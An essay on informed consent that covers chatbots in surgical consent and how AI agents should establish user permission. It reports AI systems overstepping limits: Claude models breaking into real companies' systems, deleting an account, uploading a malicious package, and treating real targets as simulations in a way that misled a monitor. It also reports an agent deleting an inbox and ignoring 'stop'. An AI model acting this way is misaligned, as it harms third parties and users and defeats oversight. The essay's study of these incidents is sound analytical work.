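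The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 38 percent figure is probably out of date. Nobody graded the doctors' answers, so there is no human error rate to compare with that figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, reports two comparisons in which ChatGPT and nurses scored about the same. One rated 73.3 percent of answers appropriate for each, and the other rated 95.0 percent appropriate for ChatGPT and 93.3 percent for nurses.

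A hospital can make a chatbot guess less by having it refuse more questions, but it may then leave legitimate ones unanswered. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot for people considering a research study, with a filter that screens out unsuitable questions. The filtered chatbot refused 97 of 100 questions that it should refuse, such as misleading questions or ones outside the study, while GPT-4 with the consent form and no filter refused 90. But the filtered chatbot answered only about 25 of 36 legitimate questions, and GPT-4 answered all of them.

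Which system is better depends on what people ask. Suppose a chatbot should refuse 10 of every 100 questions. On average, RESPECT would fail to answer about 28 of the 90 questions it should answer, and would answer 0.3 of the 10 it should refuse. GPT-4 would answer all 90, plus one of the 10 it should refuse. RESPECT's caution could still be worthwhile if an improper answer might do serious harm and each refusal sent the question to a person. It is harder to defend when the chatbot withholds plainly relevant information. For example, RESPECT avoided telling people exactly how much the study would pay them, even when they asked directly. Giorgi and colleagues have not yet tried RESPECT with real volunteers.

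A few randomized trials have involved real patients. In the most recent one that Dababneh and colleagues include, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied people having a knee replaced. Patients who used ChatGPT during the consent process were less anxious afterwards than those who did not (10.5 versus 12.8 on a 21-point scale) and more satisfied with their preparation. Lower anxiety is an ambiguous result, because a patient who understands that an infection could make her lose the new joint might reasonably worry more.

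Two earlier trials looked at patients' understanding. In 2023, Aydin and colleagues found that patients who asked GPT-3 their questions understood the risks of a heart examination better than patients who had the usual process with a doctor. In 2024, Chung and colleagues had men talk to ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation. Their doctors thought these men understood the procedure better, though a doctor's impression is weaker evidence than a test. The consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.

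Koliou and colleagues describe the direct evidence on AI-assisted consent as limited to simulations and document analyses, which overlooks these trials. Their claim that older interactive tools have stronger evidence is better justified, since 11 of 13 such tools improved comprehension in one systematic review they cite. Much of a chatbot's benefit may therefore come from getting the patient to participate actively, which does not require a language model.

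### The Consent-GPT proposal

*Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) considers handing most of the consent conversation to an app. In its hypothetical case, a patient named Jane has decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. The app explains the operation and answers her questions over several weeks, replacing a short meeting with a junior doctor. A transcript goes into her medical records, and on the day of surgery her doctor briefly confirms the information and her consent.

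The case for the app rests largely on a comparison with junior doctors, who already do much of this work. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 percent of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73 percent had never been supervised while taking consent. An app would have no other patients waiting, could give everyone the same basic information, and would leave a record for others to check. Allen and colleagues suggest that doctors may even have a duty to use such systems if the systems prove better than junior doctors. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* adds that patients already rely on leaflets and talks with several members of staff, so a chatbot would extend a familiar kind of support.

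The comparison shows that current practice is poor, but a hospital could also respond by training its junior doctors or having surgeons explain their own operations. Some places require surgeons to do this. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a surgeon must inform the patient personally and cannot delegate this to an assistant. Allen and colleagues accept that a court is unlikely to permit delegation to software if it forbids delegation to a qualified person.

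Critics have focused on what a person brings to the conversation. Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond algorithmic trust*, reply that the proposal underestimates the interpersonal side of trust. In *On the risks of depersonalizing consent and the safe implementation of LLMs*, a response to a similar proposal by Zohny and colleagues, Hildebrand (2025) argues that a conscientious professional can deal with pressure from a patient's family, adapt to an unusual situation and offer comfort. Rudra (2025), in *Simulated empathy in surgical informed consent*, worries that a chatbot's sympathetic phrases could give patients false comfort or subtly steer them, but thinks software might usefully alert staff to a distressed patient.

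Hildebrand's point about families applies to the sample conversation in the *Consent-GPT* paper. Jane types that she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and sensibly suggests talking to her partner, and perhaps to her doctor or a counselor. A nurse who heard the same remark could have asked to see Jane alone, but the app cannot tell who is with her. Under the proposal, the app passes on only the concerns it cannot sufficiently address, so it in effect decides whether Jane's worry has been settled. The paper does not require the app to assess whether patients are acting freely, on the ground that junior doctors do not formally assess this either.

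Members of the public seem to accept consent collected by an AI system as valid, but to find the process less satisfying than talking to a doctor. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery, written by GPT-4, and attributed it at random to an AI app, a junior doctor or the surgeon. Among participants told it came from the app, 87.6 percent agreed that the patient's consent was valid, compared with 96.2 percent for the junior doctor and 97.6 percent for the surgeon. The gap in satisfaction was much wider, with 59.5 percent saying they would have been satisfied with the app and more than 93 percent with either human.

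The app fared worse even though its hypothetical patient had two weeks to use it, while the conversations with a human lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery. Participants may have been reacting more to the loss of human contact than to any gap in the information. Their answers indicate how acceptable the practice would be, but not whether such consent is valid.

### Commitments and errors

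A chatbot cannot make the commitments that a surgeon makes when asking for consent. It will not perform the operation, and nobody can sue it or take away its license. Allen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, on many philosophical accounts, an AI system cannot itself "take" consent because it cannot bear moral responsibility.

Neither a chatbot nor a printed form can bear responsibility, but a hospital could take responsibility for what its chatbot says, as it already does for its forms. Somebody at the hospital has read the form. A surgeon who wants to vouch for what the chatbot told Ellen has to read her conversation, because the software composed it for her alone.

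Reading the chatbot's answers would take up some of the surgeon's time that the chatbot saves. In the Berlin study, the plain chatbot produced about 920 words of answers per patient, which would take a surgeon almost four minutes to read. The vasectomy consultations were only about three minutes shorter. With the hospital's document, the answers were about 400 words long and would take less than two minutes to read. So short answers would help the surgeon as well as the patient.

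The 2023 *Consent-GPT* paper leaves ultimate responsibility with the treating doctor and proposes that software developers share liability for harm from flaws in their systems. It also notes that British guidance expects a junior doctor to recognize when a task exceeds her competence and refer the patient to a senior colleague, whereas a language model cannot assess its own abilities in the same way. Koliou and colleagues want patients to be able to identify the clinician and the institution responsible for the information, because patients told only that a human is "in the loop" would not know whom to complain to.

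Suppose Ellen asks a chatbot how likely she is to lose the new joint, given her other illnesses. It has no data on patients like her, but it replies "less than one in a thousand." The true figure is far higher, and she then agrees to the operation. Koliou and colleagues think a language model should only explain risk estimates that come from a separate, validated statistical model, which would rule out this answer.

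Her consent is probably invalid on Dougherty's account, since she is badly wrong about a main risk. Bromwich and Millum might accept it, because nobody at the hospital hid anything to control her decision. Their answer should change if the hospital knew that its chatbot often invented figures, or took care not to find out. The hospital would then be like the researcher who deliberately avoids reading reports of a drug's risks.

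Ellen's surgeon could still catch the mistake the next day by asking her what she expects. Asking only whether the app answered all her questions would not reveal it, because she would truthfully say yes.

### How a quiz or transcript becomes a form

Hospitals could try to fill this gap by quizzing patients. Allen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that consent apps include attention checks and follow-up questions to keep patients from simply clicking through. Software can already write such questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials, and more than 85 percent of them agreed with human annotations. The model made errors when it went beyond its source text.

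Used well, a quiz finds a misunderstanding in time for someone to correct it. But it can also become a formality, like signing the form. If each question has four options and the patient may try again after a wrong answer, everybody can pass within four attempts by ruling out options. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, Ellen can pass without knowing that an infection could lead to the loss of her joint. The hospital could then record many passes but learn little about what its patients had understood. Koliou and colleagues similarly point out that teach-back by chatbot does not by itself establish that a patient has the capacity to decide, is acting freely or has validly consented.

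A transcript is better evidence than a signature, and with one the judge in the Newcastle heart case would not have had to rely on text messages. But a transcript of a chatbot's answers proves only that they appeared on a screen. It can also be used as evidence against the hospital. If Jane's surgeon operates without reading that she was afraid of upsetting her partner, a court can find the warning in her records. Later users may depend on the record even more heavily. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model already being used to review stored consent forms when researchers want to reuse trial data.

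A hospital could check whether its quiz or transcript had become a mere form in several ways:

- **Ask patients again.** A nurse who has not seen the quiz scores asks a sample of patients to explain the main risks and what those would mean for them. If nearly everyone passed the quiz but many cannot do this, the pass mark means little.
- **Follow up the failures.** If patients who fail only repeat the quiz, and no failure ever leads to a conversation or a postponed operation, the hospital is collecting passes.
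- **Look at who opens the transcripts.** The records system can show how often surgeons open them and for how long. The hospital could also put a false statement into some invented transcripts and see whether the reviewing surgeons notice.
- **Read the replies to complaints.** If a patient says she misunderstood her operation and the hospital answers only with her score, it is using the score as it once used her signature.

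The first check is the most important, because a surgeon can read every transcript and still miss what a patient has misunderstood.

### Telling patients about AI in their diagnosis

AI may also have helped make the diagnosis that led to the operation. Whether the patient must be told is mainly a question of disclosure. Manson's reasoning about the Scottish syringe makes it doubtful that Ellen has a right concerning which tools her radiologist uses to read an X-ray. Koliou and colleagues similarly distinguish consent to treatment from whether AI's role is material to it, and from the legal basis for processing the patient's data.

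Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors do not usually mention software that reads heart traces and similar aids, although these affect treatment. But they suggest that AI use may be material under the reasonable-patient standard. In surveys they cite, 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Patients may want to know about AI use without finding it significant for a decision, but given these results, a hospital cannot easily assume that they do not care.

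Another approach is to tell patients that AI is being used when they can act on that knowledge. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticizes a framework of this kind. In one of the framework's examples, a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might check it for mistakes and alert the nurse, but catching such mistakes is the hospital's job. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that informed consent cannot make deficient care permissible. It also distinguishes tools that a patient can decline, such as a chatbot that screens for depression, from those that nobody can opt out of, such as automated sepsis warnings built into the hospital's records.

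Disclosure matters more when no clinician reviews the result. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, discuss software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. They argue that patients are not told that a machine has classified their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human to check it. The paper draws on published work and has no new patient data, so it cannot show how many patients are unaware. But a patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home with untreated tuberculosis, and she cannot ask for a second opinion if she does not know that a machine read her X-ray. Brown and Yamoah therefore want a right to human review as well as disclosure. Where there is no radiologist to do the review, disclosure would be honest but would give patients little choice.

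## What an AI agent should accept as permission

An AI agent can send messages, buy tickets or delete files for its user, so its developers have to decide what it will treat as permission. They could have it rely on documented authorization, such as a stored access grant, or make it check that the user understands what she is permitting. The debate about patient consent suggests a third option, which is to require the agent to tell the user what matters to her decision before it relies on her "yes."

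Developers also decide how often an agent asks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help, while an approver mostly says yes or no to what the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues argue that the agent's capability doesn't determine the user's role, since developers can make even a very capable agent consult its user before each step.

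### Four ways to give an agent permission

Suppose Ruth connects an agent to her email account and clicks "Allow" on a screen that lists reading, sending and deleting messages. The agent described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses similar connections, called connectors, to reach services such as Google Drive. Ruth may also set standing rules, approve or deny the agent's requests as it works, and tell it in ordinary words what she wants.

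| What Ruth does | What it records | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants access to her account | The account and the functions the agent can use | What she wants done with them |
| Sets a rule, such as "ask before deleting" | Her decision about a kind of action | Cases she did not foresee |
| Approves a prompt | Her "yes" to one action at one moment | Whether she read it |
| Types an instruction | Her goal, in her own words | Most of the limits she takes for granted |

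An access grant determines what the software is able to do and little else. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, points out that the usual access systems either allow or deny each function. They cannot express a condition such as "use this data, but don't keep it after today."

Agents use tools with technical names, so a standing rule needs some way to determine which actions it covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into plain categories such as deleting and spending. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules failed to block 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked. The model also labeled five of ten deliberately difficult tools inconsistently across runs.

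Plain instructions are easy to give but hard to enforce. Yan recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting." It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was clear, but apparently nothing outside the model enforced it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research and open-source permission systems and compared them with commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents leave users to choose between constant prompts and automatic review by an AI model, which is hard to inspect and which users cannot always control. Few of the 21 systems combined low user effort with precise rules that are enforced the same way every time.

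### What people do when an agent asks

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. About 48 percent thought they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting. Another said "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the point of using an agent.

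These volunteers were describing their own habits, so the real share of careless approvals is probably higher. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 percent approval rate for prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the rate alone does not prove inattention, but someone who approves 93 requests in 100 has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

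People tire of some prompts faster than others. In the survey, 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Sixty-nine percent were less likely to permit file deletion than other actions, and 23 percent said they would never permit it. So an agent is more likely to get a considered answer if it asks rarely and makes the danger plain when it does.

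Yan tested three permission designs on 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. The first group approved or denied each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

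| | Approve everything | AI review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved a permanent deletion when asked | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the first group (interval 8 to 32 points). That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap from the AI review group could be. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but found a similar gap among those who had joined before then.

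The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked them about overreach, they approved it two thirds of the time. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. In the second group, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them.

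It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more. The comparison leaves out those who had chosen "never," but that cannot explain the whole difference. At least 17 of the 35 people in the rules group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that no task required it to, compared with 12 of 34 in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

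Yan's measure may, however, count some welcome suggestions as overreach, especially as nobody was spending real money. If someone reads the agent's request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and says yes, she has permitted the purchase, even though it was not her idea. The more worrying approvals were for actions that participants had ruled out before the simulated day began. In the rules group, the agent asked about 56 such actions, and participants approved 24.

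### The case for relying on the record

The best argument for documented authorization is that it leaves the agent little room to decide what people "really" want. An agent that acts on its own theory of the user's wishes could justify almost anything. A documented grant either includes a function or does not. The user can look up the grant, an auditor can compare it with what the agent did, and a developer can enforce it with ordinary software that can't be persuaded to make an exception.

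OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, takes much the same view. An agent and its user must share a clear understanding of what the agent may do, and the agent must stay within that scope even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Many users would welcome something like this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 percent wanted lasting logs of what an agent had done, and 56 percent wanted finer controls.

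Kadaboina's Anumati protocol (the name is Sanskrit for "consent") applies the idea to agents that deal with each other. If Ruth's agent uses another company's data service, the service publishes its terms in a form that software can read. Ruth's agent must mark each clause as understood or not, and as disputed or not, before using the service. Then, before each action, it must record which clause it checked, what it decided and why. Kadaboina contrasts this "proof of adherence" with "proof of acceptance," a timestamp showing only that somebody agreed.

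In a demonstration with two agents, the terms prohibited combining customer data to profile individuals. The protocol blocked a request for that purpose and allowed one for statistical analysis. Kadaboina also ran a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps within set limits. It found no way for an agent to use a service without a consent record, but the check covered only short histories with a few changes of terms.

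"Proof" is too strong a word for these records. The agent writes the note before it acts, so the note cannot establish what the agent then did. The agent also reports on its own understanding, and Kadaboina concedes that a malicious agent could mark a prohibition as understood and then violate it, though the false entry would make its bad faith easier to demonstrate. Ruth takes no part in this exchange. The understanding is her agent's, but under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, a contract the agent makes can bind her even if she doesn't know about it.

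Someone must also be able to act on the records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. It concludes that human oversight requires audit trails, but also an overseer with the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, and the authority to act. It also warns that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance. For example, a full log of what an agent removed from Ruth's inbox could preserve the private letters she wanted gone.

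### The case for checking understanding

A record of approval has the same weakness as a signed consent form. The weakness is worse in software because people approve things much more often and much faster. Before designing Anumati, Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that stored which version of the terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

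If Ruth had to explain in her own words what the agent was about to do, she could not approve the request without reading it. A person who thinks deleted messages can be recovered from a trash folder would reveal the mistake while the agent could still correct it. This applies teach-back to software, and it makes sense for rare and serious decisions, such as closing an account or wiping a disk.

Checking the user's understanding before every action would be intolerably slow. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they had to approve all 18. If each check took 30 seconds, the same day would require nine minutes of questions, about calendar entries as well as deletions. The checks would also be patronizing to someone like a programmer who has deleted files for twenty years and would have to pass a test before her own software deleted one.

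The agent would also be judging the user's state of mind. An agent trained to finish tasks might accept a vague answer, and a cautious one might overrule a competent adult who had expressed her wishes badly. Either way, the user would lose some control to the agent, even though the check was meant to make sure she had it.

A more basic problem is that a person can understand an act without permitting it. Ruth may know what permanent deletion is and never have asked for it. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so most probably understood what they were approving. A comprehension test would not have prevented many of those approvals.

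### "Tidy my inbox"

Ruth has given the agent the right to delete messages, and she types "tidy my inbox." The agent finds 4,000 old messages, mostly promotions but also 60 receipts and a long exchange with a former landlord about a deposit. It could sort the messages into folders, archive them, move them to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, or delete them permanently.

| Action | Access grant alone | Demonstrated understanding | An exchange about what matters |
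| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort into folders | Permitted | Permitted once she can explain it | Permitted by "tidy" |
| Archive | Permitted | Permitted once she can explain it | Permitted by "tidy," if the agent tells her where the messages are |
| Move promotions to the trash | Permitted | Permitted once she can explain how to recover them | Probably permitted, if the agent tells her about the 30 days |
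| Delete permanently | Permitted | Permitted once she knows the messages cannot come back | Permitted only if she agrees after hearing what she would lose |

Treating the access grant as permission allows too much, because the grant records what the agent is able to do. People often give others more access than they expect them to use. A cleaner with a key can enter every room and take the furniture, but she was given the key to clean. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had similar complaints. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too, while staying within its technical permissions.

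On the third answer, the grant, the instruction and any later click are evidence of what Ruth has permitted, but none of them is the permission by itself. If the evidence leaves an important question open, the agent has to ask her in words she can understand and then keep to her answer. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, she would be waiving a right for a specific act and purpose.

Someone who agrees to tidying has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion, for much the same reason that the Alder Hey parents' agreement about "tissue" did not cover hearts. An agent can tidy an inbox without destroying anything in it, so the instruction does not imply deletion. Ruth also has a say over whether her letters continue to exist, apart from where they are stored. By convention, a person who tidies a desk may stack the papers and throw out the junk mail, but does not shred the correspondence.

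The agent is better placed than Ruth to notice the problem. It has just gone through 4,000 messages that she hasn't looked at in years, and it can find out whether her email provider keeps copies. So it should tell her something like, "I've archived 4,000 old messages. I can delete the 3,200 promotions, but you couldn't get them back. I'd keep the 60 receipts and your emails with your landlord. Shall I delete the promotions?" If she says yes, she has permitted the agent to delete those 3,200 messages, but not next month's promotions.

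Asking once like this takes very little time. At eight seconds per decision, Ruth would need almost nine hours to approve 4,000 deletions one at a time, and no one would do that attentively. Even if 95 of every 100 people who typed "tidy my inbox" would have been happy with permanent deletion, asking all 100 one question would take about 13 minutes in total. Without that question, the other five would lose messages they wanted to keep.

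Under the third answer, the agent still has to decide what matters to Ruth, and it might bury the landlord's emails in a list of forty items or leave them out. But it is now judging the consequences of an action, which it can often look up, and it has less need to guess at her state of mind. Developers can also test this by planting receipts and legal letters in invented inboxes and counting how often the agent mentions them before it offers to delete anything.

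Access controls are still needed. If Ruth never wants anything deleted, she should not give the agent the ability to delete, because a limit that ordinary software enforces will hold even when the agent's judgment fails. The conversation can then settle what the agent may do with the access it has.

### Permission that did not cover the systems reached

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

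The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for a long time, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated its website as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched.

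When Anthropic later asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Yet while the model was working, authorization came up in only 1.5 percent of Anthropic's reruns of key moments.

Anthropic also changed what the model saw and measured how often it still acted against the site. Without changes, it did so in about 69 percent of reruns. The model already had the facts about its target, and adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67 percent). A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator prohibiting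 access reduced it to zero.

No record or quiz could have made these attacks permissible. The people running the exercise could permit attacks on their own machines, but only the real company could permit attacks on its website, and nobody had asked it. An agent therefore has to consider whose permission it needs as well as what its user has said. Ruth can let an agent delete her copy of a message, but she can't authorize it to break into her landlord's account and delete his.

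Even deliberately granted access has limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute had intentionally turned on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations through actions outside the test's intended scope.

The incidents in Anthropic's September report also cast doubt on records that an agent writes itself. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic ran a new monitoring system on the transcript, this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A log of an agent's stated reasons, like the one Anumati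 keeps, could mislead an auditor in the same way.

Agents may also stretch their permission because they have no way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It then broke into a system that belonged to someone else. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. When Anthropic gave another model a way to end its task without penalty, that model always quit within four turns of its original target going down.

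### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require

OpenAI's rules include an example close to the inbox case. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to show her the list of newsletters first and to suggest archiving the promotions instead of deleting them. It counts as a violation if the assistant simply starts. Unlike Ruth, this user has explicitly asked for deletion, so some people would find the suggestion to archive fussy. It seems justified for a large batch of messages she hasn't reviewed, but harder to defend if she has pointed to a single email and said "delete this."

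OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to consider backups and trial runs before actions that are hard to reverse. If the user may have mistyped, or if it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should lean toward asking before it does anything consequential. OpenAI also recognizes that constant confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, describes the same balance as filling in missing details while carefully controlling real-world effects.

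Anthropic relies more on judgment and wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." If a user wants her essay to flow better, Claude should not rewrite its content. If she asks it to fix one bug, it should mention any others it finds without necessarily fixing them. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous but not check in more than necessary on simple tasks. By this standard, an agent that permanently deleted Ruth's letters would be reading "tidy" too liberally. Anthropic also does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them.

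OpenAI's rules are easier to audit because they call for a stated scope, while Anthropic's adapt better to unforeseen requests. Neither set describes what the models actually do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

Approvals that pass through another agent are a further problem. Suppose Ruth's agent hands the clean-up to a second agent with the message "the user has approved deletion." The second agent has only a report of what Ruth said. Under OpenAI's rules, every agent that takes on part of a task must work within the original scope, and only the original user or developer can approve a wider one. So the first agent could pass on a permission Ruth had given but could not create a new one. Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for, such as users and the businesses that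 build on its models, from others whose interests Claude should only consider, and another agent's claim to speak for Ruth does not establish that she said anything.

The first agent should ask Ruth about the specific act, as a registrar should when obtaining consent for a consultant's operation. It should then pass on what it told her, what she answered and which messages she meant. Before deleting anything permanently, the second agent should check with her directly or look up her answer in a record the first agent cannot alter.

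### Stopping an agent partway through

Ruth may change her mind while the agent is working, and if she types "stop," the agent should stop. She does not need to explain herself or pass a test of understanding, because a refusal is binding even when it is based on a mistake.

The scope of a refusal can be unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open her password file may be happy for it to finish the job without the file, or she may want it to avoid anything that needs her password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until it is clear which she meant, the agent should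 treat her refusal as covering any alternative that would have the same effect as the action she refused.

A stop request also has to reach every agent involved. OpenAI requires agents that delegate work to make sure the other agents respect later changes, including requests to stop. It also wants every scope to include a time limit, after which the agent must ask again. In Anumati, a change in a service's terms immediately suspends an agent's consent until it has reviewed the new terms. The same happens if the agent's underlying model or settings change, since the changed agent may interpret the terms differently. Kadaboina leaves open what should happen to tasks already in progress, and mentions a grace period in which agents could finish those tasks but not start new ones.

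A grace period may suit a change in a service's terms, but it would be wrong for Ruth's inbox, where each further deletion adds to the harm. Some tasks, however, are unsafe to abandon immediately. If an agent has copied half of a database to a new server and switched off the old one, stopping there could leave the user without a working database. The agent should then take only the steps needed to restore a safe state and tell the user what they are.

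An agent's speed makes withdrawing consent less useful. If an agent deletes ten messages a second and Ruth takes half a minute to notice and type "stop," 300 messages are gone. Surgical patients also lose the chance to withdraw once the anesthetic takes effect, but they know when that will be. Developers can give users more time by building in a delay, such as the short countdown Yan suggests for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. For deletions, a trash folder that the agent cannot empty would give Ruth 30 days to change her mind. She should also be able to cut off the agent's access from her email account, since the researcher who lost her messages had tried telling the agent to stop.
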